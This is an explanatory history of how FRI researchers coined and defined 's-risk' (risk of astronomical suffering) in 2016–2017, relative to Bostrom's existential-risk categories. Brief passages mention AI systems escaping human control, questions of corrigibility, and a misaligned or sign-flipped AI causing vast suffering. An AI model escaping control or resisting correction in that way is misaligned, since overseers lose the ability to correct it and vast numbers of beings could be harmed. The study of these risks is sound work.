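# How the term "s-risk" was coined and first presented, 2016–2017

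## What did "existential risk" mean before 2016, and what was the Foundational Research Institute?

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. The Foundational Research Institute (FRI), a small research group in the effective altruism movement, set out the idea in a September 2016 paper by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor. In June 2017, Max Daniel gave a conference talk on s-risks, calling them "the worst existential risks". The name tied a worry about suffering to "existential risk", an older term that already had a definition and a following, though it was never obvious that the two fit together.

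### Bostrom's definition

The term "existential risk" comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) applied it to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Curtailment covers futures in which intelligent life survives but loses most of what it could have become. Extinction risk, the risk that humanity dies out, is therefore only one kind of existential risk.

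Bostrom divided existential risks into four kinds, only one of which, the "bang", is sudden extinction, whether by accident or by deliberate destruction. His examples of a bang included nuclear war and an engineered virus. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into what he called posthumanity, a society of beings greatly enhanced by technology. In a "shriek", some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a posthuman civilisation arises and then slowly and irreversibly loses the things we value.

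Bostrom's definition of existential risk depends largely on permanence. He called a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade "extremely horrible" but not existential, since humanity could eventually recover from it. The definition doesn't consider the amount of suffering, so a painless extinction would qualify, while a catastrophe that caused enormous misery could fail to qualify because it ended.

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) kept both halves of his 2002 definition, extinction and the permanent loss of potential, but made the value judgement explicit by specifying the potential for *desirable* future development. It also replaced his earlier categories of bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers with four classes: human extinction; permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the most advanced technology that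 could feasibly exist; flawed realisation, in which humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed"; and subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity without such flaws but later permanently loses its prospects. Whether humanity has gone extinct or stagnated is a factual question, but identifying a flawed realisation requires deciding what a good future would be. Bostrom says this makes existential risk partly an evaluative notion.

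A future full of suffering would most naturally belong under flawed realisation, but Bostrom's examples of that class mostly describe futures that lack something good. He imagines a wealthy civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody enjoys the wealth, and vast numbers of minds that are much less happy than they might have been. He comes closer to suffering elsewhere, when he describes a small human population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities go unused. He adds in a note that, if helping wild animals is an important value, a mature civilisation that failed to help them could also count as flawed. But he calls a realisation "dismally" flawed if only a small part of the attainable value comes about, a test that both futures worth almost nothing and futures far worse than nothing meet.

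Bostrom argues that all four classes matter so much because of the number of future lives at stake. He assumes, for simplicity, that lives usually have significant positive value, that their values add up, and that it doesn't matter when they are lived. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people, that is 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, or 10<sup>16</sup> lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point (a factor of 10<sup>-8</sup>) is then worth 10<sup>8</sup> lives, a hundred times the value of saving a million people. If future minds run mainly on computers and spread through the reachable universe, his lower bound rises to 10<sup>54</sup> years of subjective experience.

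From these figures Bostrom derives a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule puts extinction and a permanent dystopia of torture in the same category, though Bostrom allows that one existential catastrophe could be better than another, and even beneficial if it pre-empts a worse one. The calculation depends on the premise that future lives are mostly good. Someone who doubts that premise can do the same multiplication and arrive at an astronomical quantity of suffering.

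### The grid of scope and severity

The 2013 paper also contains a diagram that recurs throughout the history of s-risks. Bostrom describes a risk's seriousness by its scope (how many are affected), severity (how badly), and probability. The diagram plots scope against severity, with probability as an imagined third axis.

Scope has five levels: personal, local, global, trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all or nearly all future generations). Severity ranges from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. At the personal level, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal car crash is crushing. Genocide is also crushing, but its scope is wider. *Existential Risks* had already used the same examples in a simpler six-box grid, where the worst severity was "terminal". In the larger grid, existential risks are those with at least crushing severity and at least pan-generational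 scope.

Bostrom defines "crushing" as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in the quality of life, so the category includes both a painless death and a lifetime of agony. The 2002 version was just as broad. Its examples of a terminal outcome for one person were death, permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison.

Bostrom also put a label in parentheses at the far end of each axis. Beyond pan-generational scope is "cosmic", for a disaster that would also destroy the potential of the reachable universe to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. Beyond crushing severity is "hellish". Bostrom explains in a note that, on some theories of value, there can be states much worse than nonexistence or death, such as horrible incurable diseases, but adds, "We will not explore these conceptual possibilities in this article." Daniel's 2017 talk started from these unexplored possibilities.

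By 2013 the standard framework for existential risk had a place for outcomes worse than extinction, but its author had declined to discuss what might go there. The people who took up that question did so because of a shared moral outlook, and they met through effective altruism.

### Effective altruism and suffering-focused ethics

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Giordano Bruno Stiftung's *Effective Altruism*, a page by a German humanist foundation, describes the aim as using limited time and money to improve the lives of as many *sentient beings* as possible, including animals. Effective altruists commonly compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much better the world would be if the problem went away. Tractability is how large a part of the problem extra effort would remove. Neglectedness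 is how little work the problem already receives, which matters because the first people to work on a problem tend to achieve more than those who join later. Together, the three give a rough estimate of the good that one more unit of money or labour would do, so a small, neglected problem can rank above a huge one that many people already work on. The movement was young when FRI began. A history on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, dates the first EA Summit to 2013 and the first survey to 2014, when 813 respondents counted themselves as members. Global poverty was their most popular cause, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on risks from advanced AI, was the fourth most popular charity.

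Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize reducing suffering over creating happiness. Strict negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, so no amount of happiness can make up for it. Milder views also count happiness but require a great deal of it to outweigh a given amount of suffering. How much a person requires is their normative exchange rate. Other views set a threshold, holding that later joys can make ordinary pains worth bearing but not the worst agonies. Some people reach a similar priority through population ethics. They think preventing torment is very urgent but creating new happy beings is not, because a being that never exists misses nothing.

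FRI has not required the strict version, at least in its later statements. Now called the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), it writes on its *About us* page that suffering, "especially extreme suffering, cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". The word "easily" leaves room for several of these views. The statement also covers animals and possible artificial minds, and it places its priority on suffering within a "commonsensical value pluralism" and a strong emphasis on cooperation with people who hold other values. The statement dates from the 2020s, so it is only indirect evidence of how the group described its views in 2016.

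Someone who thinks it takes a great deal of happiness to outweigh a little suffering can accept all of Bostrom's estimates of how large the future might be and still be unsure that a larger future is better.

### How the institute began

Brian Tomasik, an American who had studied computer science, was in that position well before the institute existed. He had kept a website of essays since 2006, first called *Utilitarian Essays* and later *Essays on Reducing Suffering*. It included "The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering" and "Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering". From 2009 to 2013 he worked at Microsoft on the relevance of Bing's search results.

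Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, a chronology that Issa Rice began, records that Tomasik started a Facebook poll on 11 July 2013 to choose a name for a new organisation. It lists the post as "Name for a research institute on future suffering". The institute dates its founding to the same month. Its web domain, foundational-research.org, was registered on 30 August, and in October Tomasik left Microsoft to concentrate on research.

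The Foundational Research Institute (FRI) was tiny. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists no expenses for 2013, because volunteers did everything, and 28,422 US dollars for 2014. In 2015 two Swiss associations, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, carried out FRI's activities. They were the predecessors of the Effective Altruism Foundation, whose accounts for that year list 72,261 in spending on FRI, probably in Swiss francs, the currency of its later accounts. GBS Switzerland paid about 64,000 of that. Spending on FRI was 6.5 per cent of the network's total, slightly less than spending on Raising for Effective Giving, a fundraising project, and well below the 112,431 spent on Sentience Politics.

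According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, Sentience Politics began in 2013 as a political think tank for reducing the suffering of non-human animals, with campaigns in Switzerland and Germany. FRI therefore developed in a German-speaking branch of effective altruism where non-human suffering was already a funded political cause, although most members of the wider movement put global poverty first.

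### Founders and staff

Sources name different founders of the institute, but their accounts are compatible and together give at least three. Tomasik writes that he "helped to start" it in 2013, and an EA Forum entry on him calls him a co-founder. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Team* page lists him only as an adviser and credits Jonas Vollmer, who at one time led the institute as Co-Executive Director, with co-founding it in 2013. An older staff page of the Center on Long-Term Risk also lists Lucius Caviola, a moral psychologist, as co-founder of both the institute and its parent foundation.

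The institute's staff pages do not name Althaus or Gloor, who wrote the 2016 paper, among the founders. This is weak evidence that they had no part in the founding, because the pages date from years later and credit founders only in the short biographies of people who were still staff or advisers. A founder who had left both roles would not appear. The phrase "helped to start" also leaves room for other founders. The pages therefore leave open whether Althaus and Gloor were founders.

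The size of the institute's staff in 2016–17 is hard to establish, but some of the people who worked with it are known. Caspar Oesterheld was a researcher there from 2016 to 2018 and published a long paper on cooperation and decision theory in August 2017. According to Timelines, Kaj Sotala was at FRI in 2015, when he won one of the first AI safety grants from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Althaus and Gloor wrote for the institute in 2016, and Daniel, who now sits on its board of trustees, spoke on its behalf in 2017. The institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020 and moved from the Swiss foundation to an independent British charity at the end of 2021.

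## Who coined "s-risk", and when?

Tomasik was writing about astronomical suffering as a risk in 2011, two years before FRI existed. The name "s-risk" came later, and its earliest known appearance in print is in Althaus and Gloor's paper of September 2016. Accounts conflict over who deserves credit for the term, and two of the conflicting accounts come from the same person.

The current text of the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), by Althaus and Gloor, distinguishes existential risks from "suffering risks". A footnote to those words refers to Tomasik (2013), "who essentially coined the term". Althaus gave a different account in June 2017, in a comment on the discussion site LessWrong, where Daniel's talk had just reached many readers. He wrote that "the article that introduced the term 's-risk'", meaning his and Gloor's paper, had been on the site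 since the previous October.

Timelines has a third answer. According to its June 2017 entry, Daniel introduced s-risks in his talk, although its September 2016 entry includes a parenthetical note that the paper "seems to already mention s-risks". The paper did come first, but the mistake is easy to understand because the paper's title has only the long phrase "risks of astronomical suffering", while the talk's title begins with "S-risks".

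### The sources have changed

These claims are hard to check because the institute revised its publications after they first appeared. The paper's heading gives August 2019 as the date of the last edit, but the text uses the institute's 2020 name, the Center on Long-Term Risk, so someone edited the page again after that date.

The paper's first footnote, which credits Tomasik, is undated, so Althaus and Gloor may have written it in 2016 or added it in a later revision. The second footnote was almost certainly in the original, because it quotes a website that they consulted on 9 September 2016.

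The paper's summary has changed. An online bibliography, which lists the paper as Althaus and Gloor (2019), *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*, preserves an older version that gives "suffering risks" and "s-risks" as short forms of "risks of astronomical suffering". In today's summary they stand for "risks of cosmically significant amounts of suffering". The summaries otherwise differ only in one similar phrase. The older version is better evidence of where the abbreviation came from, because the phrase it abbreviates is in the paper's title.

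The institute also altered other documents from the period. Lukas Gloor's June 2016 report on AI safety was originally subtitled "Why 'fail-safe' measures might be our top intervention". The web version now has the more modest subtitle "In Favor of 'Fail-Safe' Measures", though Gloor's page still gives July 2016 as its last update. The current PDF has the new subtitle and the institute's new name above the old date.

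The notes for the 2017 talk, *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017), mix wording from different years. The opening paragraph defines s-risks by "cosmically significant" amounts of suffering, the phrase that also replaced the older wording in the paper. That paragraph was not part of the talk. It was first added for readers on LessWrong, one of whom had complained about scrolling a long way to find out what an s-risk was, and its present wording dates from a revision in June 2019. The text further down is still from 2017, and in it Daniel introduces himself as a representative of the Foundational Research Institute.

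Bibliographies can add to the confusion by giving the date of the latest edit as the publication date. The EA Forum wiki, for example, lists both the 2016 paper and Tomasik's much older essay under 2019, two years after the talk.

Several other documents preserve the original wording better. The transcript of Daniel's Boston talk records what he said, and his slides show the definition he gave. People who quoted the paper in 2017 copied its earlier definition, in which the suffering had to vastly exceed all that had existed on Earth so far. The Internet Archive took its first snapshot of FRI's site in April 2014, more than two years before the paper came out, so a snapshot from the autumn of 2016 would be the best evidence on whether the footnote about Tomasik is original.

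### The phrase before September 2016

The footnote cites the essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011). Tomasik wrote the first version in December 2011 and made major updates until October 2013, which explains the date in the footnote. He says a question from Rob Wiblin, another effective altruist, prompted the essay.

Tomasik argued that if humans or their descendants colonised space, they would probably cause more suffering than they prevented. He put the probability at about 70 per cent, counting only suffering and not happiness. People might spread wild animals to other planets, where most of them would live short and painful lives. Advanced civilisations might run simulations detailed enough to contain beings that feel pain. They might also rely on what he called suffering subroutines, parts of a larger program that resemble the brain's pain processes closely enough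 to suffer. He added that the largest source of suffering could be something nobody had yet thought of.

Tomasik's essay is recognisably about what people now call s-risks, but it contains neither "s-risk" nor "suffering risk", and the nearest phrase is its title. The current copy dates from July 2019, when "s-risk" had been in print for almost three years. Tomasik is unlikely to have used the term in an earlier version, because he would have had to remove it just as it was becoming common.

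His title was in use before the 2016 paper. Gloor's June 2016 report links to the essay on FRI's website, and the address contains the full title. This shows that FRI already had the long phrase, or something very close to it, three months before Althaus and Gloor's paper, though it doesn't prove that the title goes back to 2011.

The idea appears in other early writing. In 2011 Tomasik also posted "A few dystopic future scenarios" on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, describing some of the same possibilities. Iain Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010) is about a war over virtual hells, simulations built to punish the minds inside them. A LessWrong commenter cited both in 2017 to show that the concept was much older than the paper, but neither is evidence that the name was used earlier.

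The best evidence that the name was new in September 2016 is a report from that June, *Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016). Gloor argued that people who want to reduce suffering should try to steer AI development away from the worst outcomes, even if they can't secure the best ones. He discussed AI systems deliberately given bad goals, well-meant designs that go wrong because of a mistake, and systems that escape control altogether. In every case he was concerned with suffering on an astronomical scale, so he had good reason to use a short name if he had one.

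The report contains neither "s-risk" nor "suffering risk". In the abstract, he wrote instead of "risks of astronomical disvalue". In a list of research questions, he asked whether corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, would reduce "risks of astronomical suffering". Elsewhere he wrote about "bad-case scenarios" and "the worst outcomes".

The acknowledgements make the term's absence more telling. Gloor wrote that Tomasik provided the report's central idea and that Daniel and Oesterheld contributed to its ideas and scenarios. He also thanked Althaus and Sotala, among others, for feedback and edits. So the people who wrote the September paper, the man they credited with the term and the speaker who later made it popular had all worked on this text. If "s-risk" had been the institute's usual term in June 2016, one of them would probably have put it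 in.

Still, this evidence covers only published writing. Colleagues often use an abbreviation among themselves before it appears in print, so members of FRI could have been saying "s-risk" in conversation or private messages for months.

Gloor's report also suggests why the group needed a name. He explained that FRI had spent too long asking whether AI safety work as a whole was good or bad for reducing suffering. Because AI safety was such a broad category, he thought it more useful to look for the parts that would help. In September, he and Althaus divided up existential risk in the same way. They objected that Bostrom's definition grouped vast suffering with extinction, so they needed a separate word for the suffering.

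### How the two credits fit together

Althaus's footnote is attached to "suffering risks", while his LessWrong comment is about "s-risk". The two statements can both be true if Tomasik supplied "suffering risks" and the paper introduced the short forms. The documents from before September 2016 fit that account.

The footnote is not literally true, because Tomasik's essay does not contain "suffering risks". The word "essentially" appears to allow for this, since Tomasik had named the subject in his title and Althaus and Gloor shortened the name. Althaus's comment is also a weaker claim than it may seem, because someone can introduce a term without having invented it. He was speaking about his own paper, which is normally a reason for caution, but he and Gloor had credited Tomasik in the footnote.

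No available document identifies the person who first shortened the phrase to "s-risk". It could have been Althaus, Gloor or a colleague. The term was almost certainly modelled on "x-risk", already a common abbreviation for existential risk, which Althaus and Gloor give in their first paragraph.

### From the paper to the talk

The paper came out in September 2016, apparently on the 14th. On 14 October, LessWrong user ignoranceprior posted a link to it, which received four comments. That is very little discussion, given that the community was much concerned with human extinction and the paper claimed that worse outcomes were possible.

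The term nevertheless got a page on the LessWrong wiki some months before June 2017. The surviving copy of that page, *Suffering risk*, has no creation date, but it must be later than the first version because it links to Daniel's talk. The current successor page, *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, lists ignoranceprior first among its contributors, ahead of Bensinger and eFish. That suggests the person who posted the link also began the wiki page, although the order of names doesn't prove it.

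Older revisions kept on LessWrong show that the vocabulary was unsettled. An early version contrasted s-risks with "standard x-risks". An editor later changed this to "extinction risks", which was more accurate because Bostrom's existential risks had always included more than extinction. The wiki's list of links also gives the paper a slightly different subtitle, "A Neglected Global Priority", which may be a copying error or a trace of an earlier title.

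Daniel's talk reached far more people. The video went up on YouTube on 18 June 2017, and the notes appeared on FRI's website two days later. One LessWrong reader wrote that they had seen similar articles before but that this was the first to shake them. Althaus asked whether the reader had missed the 2016 paper or whether it had "(catastrophically)" failed to explain the idea. He thought the paper and the talk had similar content, so the difference in their impact puzzled him.

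After the talk, the short name began to appear on its own. In August 2017 Tobias Baumann, who later wrote for FRI's website, published *S-risks: an introduction*, whereas Althaus and Gloor had put the long phrase in their title and the abbreviation in parentheses. Baumann's text, now hosted by the Center for Reducing Suffering, first describes how powerful technology might lead to suffering on an astronomical scale, then gives "suffering risks" and "s-risks" as other names for this danger.

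### Rival names

"Suffering risk" leaves out the scale that "risks of astronomical suffering" specifies, so someone new to the shorter term could reasonably apply it to minor suffering. The wiki's editors seem to have noticed the problem. A later version of their page begins with "(Astronomical) suffering risks", and the page now has the long phrase as its title, with "S-risks" in parentheses.

Other names were based on "existential" rather than "suffering". According to the footnote that credits Tomasik, Bostrom had used "hyper-existential catastrophe". The prefix implies something beyond an existential catastrophe, much as "hellish" lies beyond "crushing" in his 2013 diagram. But nothing in the name refers to suffering, and a new reader might take it to mean a catastrophe that destroys more than one civilisation.

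Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped to found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a similar term, "hyperexistential risk", more narrowly. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, on the explanatory website Arbital, he defined it as a "fate worse than death". Specifically, he meant any advanced AI system whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips, a stock example in this literature of a goal that nobody would value.

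Yudkowsky used the word in arguing that the first advanced AI systems should contain no detailed description of outcomes worse than death, so that a small mistake could not bring one about. If engineers gave a system an exact description of everything people value, a single error that reversed a plus and a minus sign could make it pursue whatever people would most hate. Someone trying to blackmail the system could also work out from the description which threat would be most effective. Yudkowsky last updated the page on 5 December 2017, after the talk. That date doesn't show when he first used the word, so it is unclear from the page whether his term or "s-risk" is older.

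The two terms also go with different views about where the danger lies. Yudkowsky considered hyperexistential catastrophes rare special cases. He thought most goals would lead an AI system to kill everyone, but only a system that specifically sought out or identified terrible outcomes would produce something worse. Tomasik had argued that a paperclip-making AI might cause a great deal of suffering without aiming to. It might experiment on sentient creatures in its scientific research, and the many robots it needed to run its mines and factories might be able to suffer. Gloor's 2016 report made a similar argument. The paperclip universe, Yudkowsky's example of an outcome no worse than death, could therefore be an s-risk for Tomasik and Gloor.

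LessWrong wiki editors changed their minds about how s-risks and hyperexistential risks overlap. In one version they wrote that some s-risks are not hyperexistential, because a universe full of mildly unhappy experiences would be an s-risk but probably not a fate worse than death. In a later version they replaced mild unhappiness with severe suffering and concluded that all s-risks are arguably hyperexistential. They were still unsure whether every hyperexistential risk is an s-risk.

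## How was an s-risk defined, and is it a kind of existential risk?

By the summer of 2017 the name "s-risk" had caught on, but its meaning was still changing. Members of FRI offered three slightly different definitions between September 2016 and the end of 2017, and the institute later replaced all three with a fourth. They also gave conflicting answers on whether s-risks are a kind of existential risk. Much of the difficulty came from futures so large that they could contain vast suffering and still be very good overall.

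### The definitions of 2016 and 2017

Althaus and Gloor's original definition, which survives in quotations from 2017, covered any event that would cause an astronomical amount of suffering, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". It set a minimum for total suffering but not for how badly each being suffers, so mild discomfort would qualify if enough beings felt it.

In June 2017, Daniel added the condition that each individual's suffering be severe. The written notes for his talk define an s-risk as one whose bad outcome would involve "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", and they keep the comparison with all suffering on Earth so far. On stage he said "severe involuntary suffering", according to the transcript, *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*. The word "involuntary" would exclude pain that people choose, such as a marathon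 runner's, but it never became standard. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, a later introduction on the institute's website, DiGiovanni explains that the definition doesn't depend on whether the suffering is involuntary. He concentrates on involuntary suffering partly because fewer people dispute that all of it is bad.

The third definition comes from Sotala and Gloor (2017), *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, a journal article that the two FRI researchers submitted at the end of August 2017. They used Daniel's sentence almost unchanged, replacing "cosmic" with "astronomical" but keeping "severe". The LessWrong wiki page by ignoranceprior and colleagues has a similar condition, "intense suffering".

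### How bad is "severe"?

None of these definitions specifies how bad suffering has to be to count as severe. Sotala and Gloor came closest, by adapting the grid of scope and severity from Bostrom's 2013 paper. Their version has two scopes, personal and global, and three severities, endurable, terminal and hellish. For one person, their examples are a stolen car, death, and long torture followed by death. For the world, they are a thinning of the ozone layer, extinction, and a "global hellscape".

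The label "hellish" was Bostrom's own. Sotala and Gloor pointed out that he had placed no concrete outcome under it, and they took this to imply that extinction was still the worst case. This is slightly unfair to Bostrom, who had deliberately left hellish outcomes aside.

Sotala and Gloor cited research on patients to show that individuals can face fates worse than death. In one study, most hospital patients with severe illnesses judged that being incontinent, relying on a feeding tube to live or being unable to get out of bed would be worse than death. Since these judgements were made in advance, Sotala and Gloor added that several countries allow voluntary euthanasia and that people in very poor health have chosen it. This is decent evidence that people consider some lives worse than death. It gives much less support for extending the idea to civilisations, because nobody experiences a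 civilisation's whole existence and can report on it. Judging a civilisation's fate requires adding up the lives within it, and the result depends on the method used.

Sotala and Gloor started with the simplest possible sum. A predominantly happy life counts as +1, a predominantly unhappy life as −1, and never existing as 0. A world with six billion unhappy people and four billion happy ones then comes to minus two billion, which is worse than an empty world. From this they built three categories, and one outcome can fall into several of them:

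- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, a fraction of the population suffers hellishly at some point in time, and the population is so large that this fraction's suffering overwhelms all the suffering in Earth's history.
- In a *net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time.
- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among everybody who will ever live, so later generations never make up the balance.

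The categories distinguish the amount of suffering from its proportion, which the one-line definitions do not, but they are still crude. If 51 per cent of people are mildly content and 49 per cent are in agony, happy lives outnumber unhappy ones, so the world falls outside the second category, though few people would choose to be born into it at random. A net suffering outcome can also be small. An island of three people, two of them miserable, would fit the definition.

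Sotala and Gloor used the categories to explain which outcomes people with different moral views should worry about. Classical utilitarians, who add up happiness and subtract suffering, think 10<sup>20</sup> miserable lives are as bad as 10<sup>20</sup> happy lives are good. They would want to avoid all three outcomes, but might accept either of the first two in exchange for enough happiness elsewhere or later. They could not accept the third, because by definition nothing makes up for it.

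### One unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones

Althaus and Gloor had a numerical example in their paper, and it caused more argument than the definition itself. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's current text, they imagine an event that would create 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in a future that already contains 10<sup>35</sup> happy ones. They call this an s-risk but not an existential risk. (Some copies drop the superscripts, leaving 1025 unhappy beings and 1035 happy ones, which makes nonsense of the point.)

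Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that a single star could support 10<sup>25</sup> minds. On that estimate, the unhappy beings would need one star and the happy ones ten billion, which is at most a tenth of the stars in our galaxy. With one unhappy being for every ten billion happy ones, the Earth's present human population would contain less than one unhappy person.

Whether the 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings in the example would "vastly exceed" all past suffering on Earth, as the original definition requires, depends partly on how much insects suffer, if they suffer at all. Roughly 10<sup>11</sup> humans have ever lived, so the event would create about a hundred trillion unhappy beings for each of them, and it would seem to qualify easily if only human suffering counted. But the definition includes *all* suffering, and many people in FRI's circle thought that animals, including very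 small ones, might suffer. A common rough estimate puts the number of insects alive at any moment at 10<sup>19</sup>, and insects have existed for some 400 million years. Even at one generation a year, around 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> of them have lived, several hundred times the number of unhappy beings in the example. The later definitions add another doubt because they use the word "severe", which is stronger than "unhappy".

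The second half of Althaus and Gloor's claim, that the event isn't an existential risk, is easier to check. If the 10<sup>25</sup> beings were happy instead of unhappy, and each life counted as +1 or −1, the future would be better by 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, or two ten-billionths of its total value. Althaus and Gloor concede in a footnote that potential goes unrealised in this "rather weak sense", but the loss is too small to count as a drastic curtailment.

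The Effective Altruism Foundation, which ran FRI, was setting up a research fund, and its announcement, *Launching the EAF Fund*, described the fund's mission as addressing "worst-case risks (s-risks)" from artificial intelligence. In November 2018 a reader quoted the example and questioned how it could be a worst case, writing that such a future would be "a pretty amazing outcome" for them and not something that anyone should prevent.

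The reader was quoting an older wording, in which the event *leads to* a future containing both the happy and the unhappy beings. Preventing that event would mean losing all 10<sup>35</sup> happy lives. In the current wording, the future "already contains" the happy beings and the event only adds the unhappy ones, so preventing it wouldn't reduce anyone's happiness. This small revision removes most of what the reader found objectionable. The paper doesn't date the revision, but it must have been made after this exchange or shortly before it.

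One of the fund's managers accepted the criticism of the mission statement, and the foundation changed it to say that the fund would address "the worst s-risks", conceding that some s-risks aren't among the worst outcomes. The manager added that the team had already been thinking about changing the definition because of similar feedback, and that it might make more sense for "s-risk" to refer only to the few per cent of scenarios that account for most of the expected suffering. This suggestion assumed that s-risks are heavy-tailed, with a few extreme cases making up most of the total.

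Another reader did not want the change. They thought that the part of the future with 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy individuals did sound like an s-risk, and that a universe could be good overall and still contain something worth worrying about. The manager agreed that people could reasonably work on such cases if they had a way to remove the suffering without endangering everything else. This is difficult because people have only crude ways of influencing the far future.

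### The replacement

The paper now defines s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering "in cosmically significant amounts", meaning significant relative to expected future suffering. Expected future suffering is the sum of the suffering in each possible future multiplied by that future's probability. The sum includes only suffering that people can do something about, which DiGiovanni explains as suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control. Without that restriction, the suffering of civilisations in galaxies unreachable from Earth might make the sum so large that nothing within human influence would look significant.

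The change is usually dated to 2019, but that isn't certain. The team was reconsidering the definition by late 2018, but the comment that told readers of the fund's announcement about the new definition begins "We at CLR", and the institute didn't take that name until 2020.

| Date | Definition | Amount of suffering | Compared with | Condition on each being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Althaus and Gloor, original text | Astronomical scale | All past suffering on Earth | None |
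| June 2017 | Daniel, on stage | Cosmic scale | All past suffering on Earth | Severe and involuntary |
| June 2017 | Daniel, written notes | Cosmic scale | All past suffering on Earth | Severe |
| August 2017 | Sotala and Gloor | Astronomical scale | All past suffering on Earth | Severe |
| 2019 or later | Center on Long-Term Risk, revised text | Cosmically significant | Expected future suffering that people can influence | None |

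Gloor, whom the foundation credited in 2018 with having "helped coin and establish the term s-risks", later gave two reasons for the change. The first was that the old definition put people off. Under it, a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants had occasional headaches could be an s-risk, since enough headaches would add up to more than all of Earth's past suffering. Calling that an s-risk seemed to imply that people should prevent the whole utopia. FRI had never meant this, but readers kept raising it. A related worry was that if humanity settled a great many planets and made each one roughly like Earth, with as much suffering as Earth has today, the total suffering would be astronomical, yet it was far from obvious that this would be a bad future.

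His second reason was that if the label covered cases that even people devoted to reducing suffering would rank low, others might conclude that s-risks in general were unimportant. Under the new definition, an s-risk has to make a real difference to total suffering, so anyone who cares about the far future and gives some weight to suffering has a reason to take it seriously, as long as it isn't too improbable or too hard to influence.

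Gloor's headache example applies only to the 2016 wording, because Daniel, Sotala and Gloor had already excluded headaches by adding "severe". But requiring severity doesn't exclude a tiny minority in torment within an enormous and otherwise happy population, so the institute still had a reason to change the comparison.

The example of 10<sup>25</sup> unhappy beings seems to fail the new test. A one per cent chance of a future with 10<sup>35</sup> miserable beings would alone add 10<sup>33</sup> miserable beings to the expected total, and 10<sup>25</sup> is one hundred-millionth of that. For the example to reach even one per cent of the expected total, the chance of the far worse future would have to be below one in a hundred million, and few people worried about s-risks are confident that it is that low. In 2018 the fund manager had doubted that the futures that matter most to people focused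 on suffering included any with ten billion times more happy people than unhappy ones. Yet Althaus and Gloor still call the example an s-risk a paragraph below the new definition, where it seems to be left over from the old one.

The older wording has survived elsewhere. Knutsson's 2025 philosophy article, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, explains s-risks with a sentence from a 2022 book by Baumann that is close to Sotala and Gloor's definition. Knutsson adds that a future containing both horrible and fortunate lives still counts, provided the severe suffering in it is vast. DiGiovanni quotes the new wording but cites it as "Althaus and Gloor 2016", so someone who follows the reference could easily believe that the term had always had its present meaning.

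### A definition that depends on unrelated events

In the same discussion under the fund's announcement, a reader criticised the new definition. The reader began with the most literal interpretation, that an event is an s-risk if its happening would significantly raise expected suffering. This interpretation absurdly excludes near-certain catastrophes. If a terrible event has a 99.9999999 per cent chance of happening, the expected total already includes almost all the suffering it would cause, so its happening would raise that total by only a billionth of that suffering.

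The reader's fix was to compare two futures, one with the event and one without it, and ask whether the difference between them is large relative to the expected total. Alternatively, one could compare the suffering the event would cause with the suffering everything else is likely to cause. Either version handles the near-certain catastrophe correctly.

But any rewording of this kind leaves a problem, because whether an event is an s-risk can still arguably depend on the probability of unrelated events. Suppose one event would cause 10<sup>25</sup> units of suffering and has a 50% chance of happening, while a second, unconnected event would cause 10<sup>30</sup> units but has a one-in-a-million chance. Expected suffering is 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> from the first event plus 10<sup>24</sup> from the second, or 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> in total. The first event would cause more suffering than this total,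 so it is plainly an s-risk. Now suppose new evidence raises the second event's probability to one in a hundred. The second event then adds 10<sup>28</sup> to expected suffering, and the first would cause only about a thousandth of the total. The first event has arguably stopped being an s-risk, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

The reader thought that some people would find this unintuitive, and that it depended on one's perspective. Letting an event's status depend on other events is reasonable for deciding what to work on. Somebody with limited time should care less about the first event after learning that a disaster a hundred thousand times larger is a serious possibility. But the new definition is awkward as a name for a kind of outcome. Two people can agree about what an event would do and how likely it is, yet disagree on whether it is an s-risk because their estimates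 about other events differ. The old definition had vague boundaries, but whether an event counted as an s-risk didn't depend on such estimates.

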